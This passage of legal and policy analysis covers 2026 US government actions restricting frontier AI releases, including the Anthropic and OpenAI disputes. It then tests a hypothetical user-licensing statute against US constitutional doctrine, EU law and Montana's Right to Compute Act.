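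A separate dispute shows that American courts' deference to the government has limits. In February and March 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

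The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. In it, officials warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had deployed them. The statute required a finding that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. Officials repeated that phrase without discussing any such measures, although the department could have stopped buying Claude. The judge held that the decision failed even under maximum deference, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access.

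The June export order was easier to defend on the facts. It followed a specific report of a technical weakness, while the judge found that the supply-chain decision was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government can also make a stronger claim of urgency when a model is already on sale. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, which would have helped a challenger argue that it was retaliation too. The government also later accepted a milder measure, a better classifier that Anthropic produced in less than three weeks. Lutnick could have set a deadline for that repair and required a licence only if Anthropic missed it. If Sacks is right, officials had already tried something similar, so a court would have needed to find out what they asked for and how long they gave Anthropic.

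### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely in late June, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

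OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the first Mythos users, it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and said it should not become "the long-term default". But OpenAI thought cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The administration gave the go-ahead for that release on 8 July.

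The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and reviewed it with several large technology companies, but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only the companies that might take part would know the details. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving out open models is strange from a safety point of view, because a review before release would be more useful for an open-weight model than for one its developer can switch off.

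Secrecy about the tests is easier to justify than secrecy about the procedure. Publishing the exact hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker what to target. An attacker would seem to benefit less from knowing how long a review takes or whether a company can appeal. The Next Web reported that the White House had not classified the framework itself. The White House still had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

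The government has since relied on further promises from the industry. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House announced on 4 December that companies had agreed to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire outside auditors.

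### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides, without a statute, what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also warns that an administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

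The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the June executive order disclaimed compulsory licensing. Sacks describes the action against Anthropic as an exceptional response to one company's refusal to fix a serious problem.

The charge is clearly right about the 18 days in June, when Anthropic needed an actual licence. It is mostly right about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back until the administration agreed to a wider release. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which further partners could have Mythos. The charge is harder to prove for the framework, because the public does not know what happens to a company that declines to take part. If nothing happens, the administration could say so in writing, and the charge would be much weaker.

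An informal system may also be worse for companies than an open licensing law. Applicants for the gun permits that the Supreme Court approved in *Bruen* at least know the criteria, while OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no right of appeal. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they want Congress to set the conditions.

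### When pressure counts as government action

Courts have long been willing to treat nominally voluntary compliance as coerced. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission was running a system of informal censorship and ruled for the publishers, even though the distributor had technically chosen to stop.

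In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. Officials may still try to persuade a company. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

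The GPT-5.6 request is a close case by those standards. The two White House offices do not license AI models, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. But they made the request while the Commerce Department was still keeping Fable, a competing model, off the market, so OpenAI would have known what the government could do. A judge would want to read the messages between the offices and OpenAI, but OpenAI, which has those messages, has shown no wish to sue.

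A customer left out of the preview would find it harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in future. OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, since the company announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. They would still have needed to know who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. If officials could veto names, excluding a company was at least partly the government's decision. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so the customer would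 also have to persuade a court that using an AI model is a form of speech or a way of receiving it.

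## A law limiting powerful AI to licensed users, tested step by step

The White House's voluntary framework is hard to test against any legal standard because its terms are secret. A statute would be public. Suppose that Congress passed one with these terms:

- The law covers an AI system once published tests show that it gives people substantial help in making pathogens or attacking software, beyond what they could get elsewhere.
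- Only organisations with a licence from a public office may use such a system, and nobody may supply one to anyone else.
- An applicant must name a responsible person, put staff with access through a security check and keep records of how they use the system.
- The office must license every organisation that meets its published criteria. It has 30 days to decide and must give reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in a federal court.

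The design follows the Federal Select Agent Program for dangerous germs.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators from both parties supported the idea of an agency. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to register with an independent oversight body, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*.

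Several later bills used other controls. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

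Proposals for government approval of AI models returned in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies contest the decision in federal court. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. It would ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

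All these proposals regulate developers, whereas the hypothetical statute licenses users. The closest published scheme is Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), under which regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the lowest tier anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the highest, with identity checks and logs.

### Does the statute restrict speech?

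If using an AI system does not involve free speech, courts will apply only rational-basis review to the statute and will almost certainly uphold it. Lawyers disagree about whether free speech is involved for the people who make the system, those who prompt it and those who read its output.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output for two reasons. The first is the reader's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee requested it by card. Foreign governments had doubtful speech rights, but Americans who wanted the material had a right to read it. The second reason is editorial control. An AI company chooses the training data, the model's aims and its guardrails, and Barthold compares these choices to a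 newspaper editor's.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when an AI produces an answer. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, but the company designs its model to produce almost anything, including opinions its staff have never considered or would reject, and cannot predict a particular answer. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because the user wants to hear something new, and the AI itself has no rights. Salib still thinks the First Amendment covers listening to a speaker who has no rights, and using AI as a tool for writing or thinking. But he thinks these activities get weaker protection, so a law restricting them would face intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test.

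Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, would give users even less. They argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech, and people can have little or no right to receive it. *Lamont* does not settle that point, because people had written the propaganda in that case. But Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, offers a sensible answer, which is to ask whether the words carried meaning for the reader. An appeals court once refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, but as Dobson Santiago points out, it did not decide whether a person who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim.

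Salib is more persuasive about the speaker, because a company that cannot foresee an answer is not obviously expressing itself. Barthold has the stronger argument about the reader, since a student learns from that answer just as she would from a book. *Lamont* also makes it hard to treat readers' rights as minor, although the Court did not say which level of scrutiny it was applying.

The free-speech objection is stronger, however, against the half of the statute that deals with pathogens than against much of the half that deals with software attacks. Someone who asks a chatbot how a virus enters a cell reads the answer, but someone who sets an AI agent to break into a network may read nothing, because the agent sends commands to machines. At a congressional panel in September, which NetCaucus (2026) transcribed, Barthold called chatbots fairly straightforward but agreed that agents complicate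 matters.

### Computer code and chatbots in court

Judges have already considered computer code, which can both convey ideas and run a machine. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program because export rules classed it with weapons. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

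*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but it pointed to intermediate scrutiny because code also does things. The Second Circuit applied that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which involved an order under a federal copyright law against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court upheld the order because it targeted what the program did. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the same approach to the same law in 2022.

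These cases would mostly help a developer who wants to publish an open-weight model, which the statute's ban on supply would prevent. A customer who sends prompts to a company's server publishes no code. Even the developer would have trouble, because a model's weights, unlike the source code that programmers read, are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

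No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind a companion chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled in January 2026. A Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT without deciding whether chatbot output is speech. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

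Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, reads recent Supreme Court decisions as weakening the companies' position and expects intermediate scrutiny for rules that apply to all chatbots. The hypothetical statute covers only some systems, selected for what they can help people do. Where that help consists of words, a challenger would call the law content-based. *Chiles* supports the challenger because the Supreme Court held there that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by labeling it treatment. The government would answer that the statute leaves every textbook and scientific paper available and applies regardless of anyone's opinions. Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test, but only by a narrow margin.

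### The evidence each level of scrutiny requires

**Rational-basis review** requires almost no evidence, as *Lee Optical* showed. The law would not fail because the same information was in a library or an equally dangerous model remained free to download. A challenger would have to show, as Tennessee's casket sellers did, that the law only protected established businesses, and could not do so because of the danger from pathogens.

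**Intermediate scrutiny** requires proof that the danger is real and that the law will reduce it in a direct and material way, a formula that Atkinson and colleagues take from a 1994 Supreme Court case on cable television. The government would need evidence on four points:

- *The system's contribution.* Researchers could give similar people either the covered system or ordinary sources, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task.
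- *The source of the threat.* Records of attempted misuse could show whether it comes from people whom a licence would exclude.
- *The effect of licensing.* An estimate of the misuse prevented would have to leave out people who could switch to an open-weight model.
- *The cost.* The government would have to count the honest researchers and defenders who lose access, and say what they could use instead.

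The government's case on the first point is good for software, because Mythos has already shown that it can find flaws, and attackers could use that ability. There is less public evidence for pathogens. Judges would probably still accept a reasonable forecast, as they did in *TikTok*, rather than make the government wait for an epidemic.

The rule that only organisations may hold a licence is the statute's weakest part. For an independent security researcher, however trustworthy, it is a ban rather than a check. The government could argue that an organisation supervises its staff and protects its accounts. That argument is convincing for pathogens, which people normally study in laboratories, but much less so for software, because individuals find many flaws and Anthropic already gives some of these people access after checking their identity. The statute would probably survive intermediate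 scrutiny if Congress let individuals apply for the software functions.

Under **strict scrutiny**, the argument would be mainly about less restrictive alternatives, since preventing an epidemic is plainly a compelling interest. A challenger would propose leaving the model on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, as Anthropic does with Fable. The government would need figures on how often people get past those safeguards and how many honest requests they block. The challenger might also propose screening all DNA orders, which would help with pathogens but not with software attacks. An emergency shutdown order, as in the July bill, comes too late to stop an attack that spreads in hours, and it cannot recall a downloaded model.

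The government would also have to explain any gap in the law. If attackers could get the same help from foreign open-weight models, judges would ask why Americans should lose access to the restricted product. Salib expects that some narrow safety rules could survive this test but that the most effective ones would be hard to defend. Barthold is more pessimistic about current proposals, but his main examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. A bad outcome in those cases would harm far fewer people than an epidemic would.

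The result is uncertain, and it could change with the technology. The better the safeguards on public models work, the harder it will be for the government to prove that it needs licences too.

### Rules for licensing speech

A challenger would also call the statute a prior restraint, because users need official approval before they can get the system's answers. A licence to use a machine that produces text looks uncomfortably similar to the printing licences England required until 1695, and early American ideas of press freedom grew largely out of opposition to such systems. The government would reply that an unlicensed printer could not lawfully print at all, whereas an unlicensed user could still write, publish and use every other AI system.

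Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of restraint. Classifying AI research and stopping scientists from publishing it would be the classic kind, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a scheme for approving access to models would be an administrative restraint, which courts are likely to allow if the procedure is fair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, presents it as a starting point for later work (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), but the distinction fits the older cases reasonably well.

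The leading case on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the system because the censors had no fixed deadline and an owner could wait months for a court ruling. Later cases relaxed some of the requirements set in *Freedman* for licences that do not depend on the content of particular works. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), a case about an adult bookshop in Colorado, the Court accepted ordinary court procedures for reviewing licence refusals where officials applied neutral criteria and judges could decide promptly.

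The hypothetical statute has three features that matter here:

- **Fixed criteria.** A duty to pass a "security check" is too vague unless the law lists the grounds for failure, as the select agent rules do. "Substantial help" also needs a published threshold. The office could keep the test questions secret, but not the standard that a system has to meet.
- **A short deadline.** Thirty days is probably acceptable. If the office misses it, the applicant should be able to go to court at once. Automatic approval would satisfy free-speech concerns better, but that is how the man who attacked the Charleston church got his pistol.
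- **Prompt court review.** The right to sue means little if a ruling takes two years, by which time the model will be obsolete. Congress could tell judges to give these cases priority.

The office would also have to designate new systems quickly, since companies release them every few months and federal rulemaking usually takes longer. Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure the largest obstacle to approving AI models, ahead of the First Amendment. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the threshold into the statute and letting the office designate each system by order once it had the test results.

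### What a refused applicant could demand

The Constitution separately forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), an applicant has a property interest in a licence only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a hope of getting it. That claim usually comes from a law that says who must receive the benefit. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to spell out what AI companies are entitled to and when the entitlement begins. The hypothetical statute probably entitles every qualified applicant to a licence, because the office must license anyone who meets the criteria.

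Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much procedure an applicant can demand depends on the importance of the person's interest, how far extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government. A security firm may lose much of its business without a licence, and a records check can easily confuse two people with the same name. Sending written reasons and reading a reply would add little burden, so a refused firm should get both, though probably not a full hearing with witnesses.

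Secret evidence makes this harder. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. An applicant for an AI license whom officials suspect of foreign ties could ask for the same treatment.

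An organisation that already has a licence is in a stronger position than an applicant because it has built its work around the system. The office should normally give it notice and hear its side before revoking the licence. If records show that someone on its staff is attacking a hospital, the office could suspend access first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

### The same law in Europe

An EU member state might not be free to pass this law. The EU's AI Act, which sets common rules for AI, generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the use of AI unless the Act allows them. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, but that exclusion would not cover drug companies or ordinary software firms.

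If the Act did not rule out the law, judges would test whether it was proportionate. The state could rely on precaution about the danger because the systems are so new. But judges would still ask how a licence reduces that danger, as they did with Germany's fixed medicine prices.

Consistency might be the hardest requirement. A state that licensed hosted models but ignored equally capable downloadable ones would treat similar risks differently. The hypothetical statute covers both, at least on paper. As in *Ker-Optika*, judges might also divide the activity into stages and ask why someone who wants only to repair their own software needs the same licence as someone designing a virus. A version with separate licences for biology and security would meet that objection and would probably pass.

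The EU could instead adopt the law for all its members. European judges defer more to the EU legislature than to national ones, and generally overturn such a choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The same statute would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if the EU passed it than if Germany did.

### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires limits on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines computational resources to include machine learning and online services, and it lists permits among the government actions it restrains, so it would clearly cover a Montana version of the licensing statute.

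Montana's Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Courts applying strict scrutiny normally decide separately whether an interest is compelling and whether a milder measure would achieve it. Under the Act's definition, the state has no compelling interest if a milder measure would work, though the practical result would usually be the same.

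The Act gives four examples: risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from people who knowingly distribute deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centres. The list omits pathogens and software attacks, but it is not exhaustive, and preventing an epidemic must qualify if preventing data-centre nuisances does. The outcome would depend on whether safeguards on public models could achieve the same aim. The state might also argue that using a covered system without a licence is not a "lawful purpose", but then it could justify any new ban by pointing to the ban itself.

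The Act cannot stop Congress from restricting AI to licensed users, because it applies only to state and local bodies and has a clause denying any power to pre-empt federal laws. Even without those limits, a valid federal law would override it under the US Constitution. The draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws, according to Stan. Montana could still decline to help enforce a federal licensing law, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. The federal licensing office would then have to do its own checks in Montana.

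A later Montana legislature can amend or repeal the Act, like any other statute. The legislature declared that the right is already part of the state constitution's protections for property and expression, but only Montana's courts can settle whether it is. Ohio legislators proposed a similar statute in 2025, and some in New Hampshire proposed a constitutional amendment, which would be much harder for a later legislature to undo. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to copy, has published a model version.

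### Three changes to the statute

**A licence for all general-purpose AI.** Suppose Congress decided that dangerous functions were too hard to separate and required a licence to use any general-purpose system. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it restricted far more speech than protecting children required. The AI licensing law would exclude nearly everyone, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Americans said they used AI to find information. The law would fail intermediate scrutiny, even with fair criteria and a quick appeal.

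**Officials choose freely.** Suppose instead that the office could license whichever organisations it considered suitable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a much smaller power, a mayor's wide discretion over permits for newspaper vending boxes on public pavements. The Court reasoned that officials could use such discretion to punish newspapers they disliked, and it did not require proof that the mayor had done so.

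Letting officials refuse a licence at will also weakens a refused applicant's claim to fair procedure, because no one is entitled to such a licence. The applicant would have to rely more on the free-speech argument. European judges would reject this version too, because they require criteria for prior authorisation to be objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

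**Only the hazardous functions.** In the last version, anyone may use the model, but a user needs a licence before it will write working attack code or help modify a dangerous virus. This burdens far fewer people and resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. A law that singles out answers on particular subjects looks more like regulation of content than a law that covers a whole system, so this version is more likely to face strict scrutiny, a harder test, though it is also more likely to pass.

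A licensing law would need careful drafting. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. A post in the Techdirt collection *strict scrutiny* (Masnick and Gellis) condemned such apps but called the ban ridiculously overbroad. A ban on help with "viruses" could similarly cover a school biology lesson. The statute would have to define particular tasks, and the government would have to show that companies' classifiers could recognise those tasks accurately enough to leave most research unaffected.

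In the table below, "P" marks a prediction. The other entries follow from settled law or from the wording of the Montana Act. The entries for Europe assume that the AI Act lets a member state pass the law.

| Test | Original statute | All general-purpose AI | Officials choose freely | Hazardous functions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Passes if individuals can apply for software functions (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Passes (P) |
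| Strict scrutiny | Uncertain (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Uncertain, but the best chance (P) |
| Prior restraint | Passes with clear criteria and prompt review (P) | Procedure could pass, but the law is too broad (P) | Fails if using AI counts as speech | Passes with the same safeguards (P) |
| Fair procedure after a refusal | Reasons and a chance to reply (P) | Reasons and a chance to reply (P) | Little protection, because there is no entitlement | Reasons and a chance to reply (P) |
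| European proportionality | Passes with separate licences for biology and security (P) | Fails (P) | Fails | Passes (P) |
| Montana Act, if Montana passes the law | Uncertain (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Best chance (P) |
| Montana Act, if Congress passes the law | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
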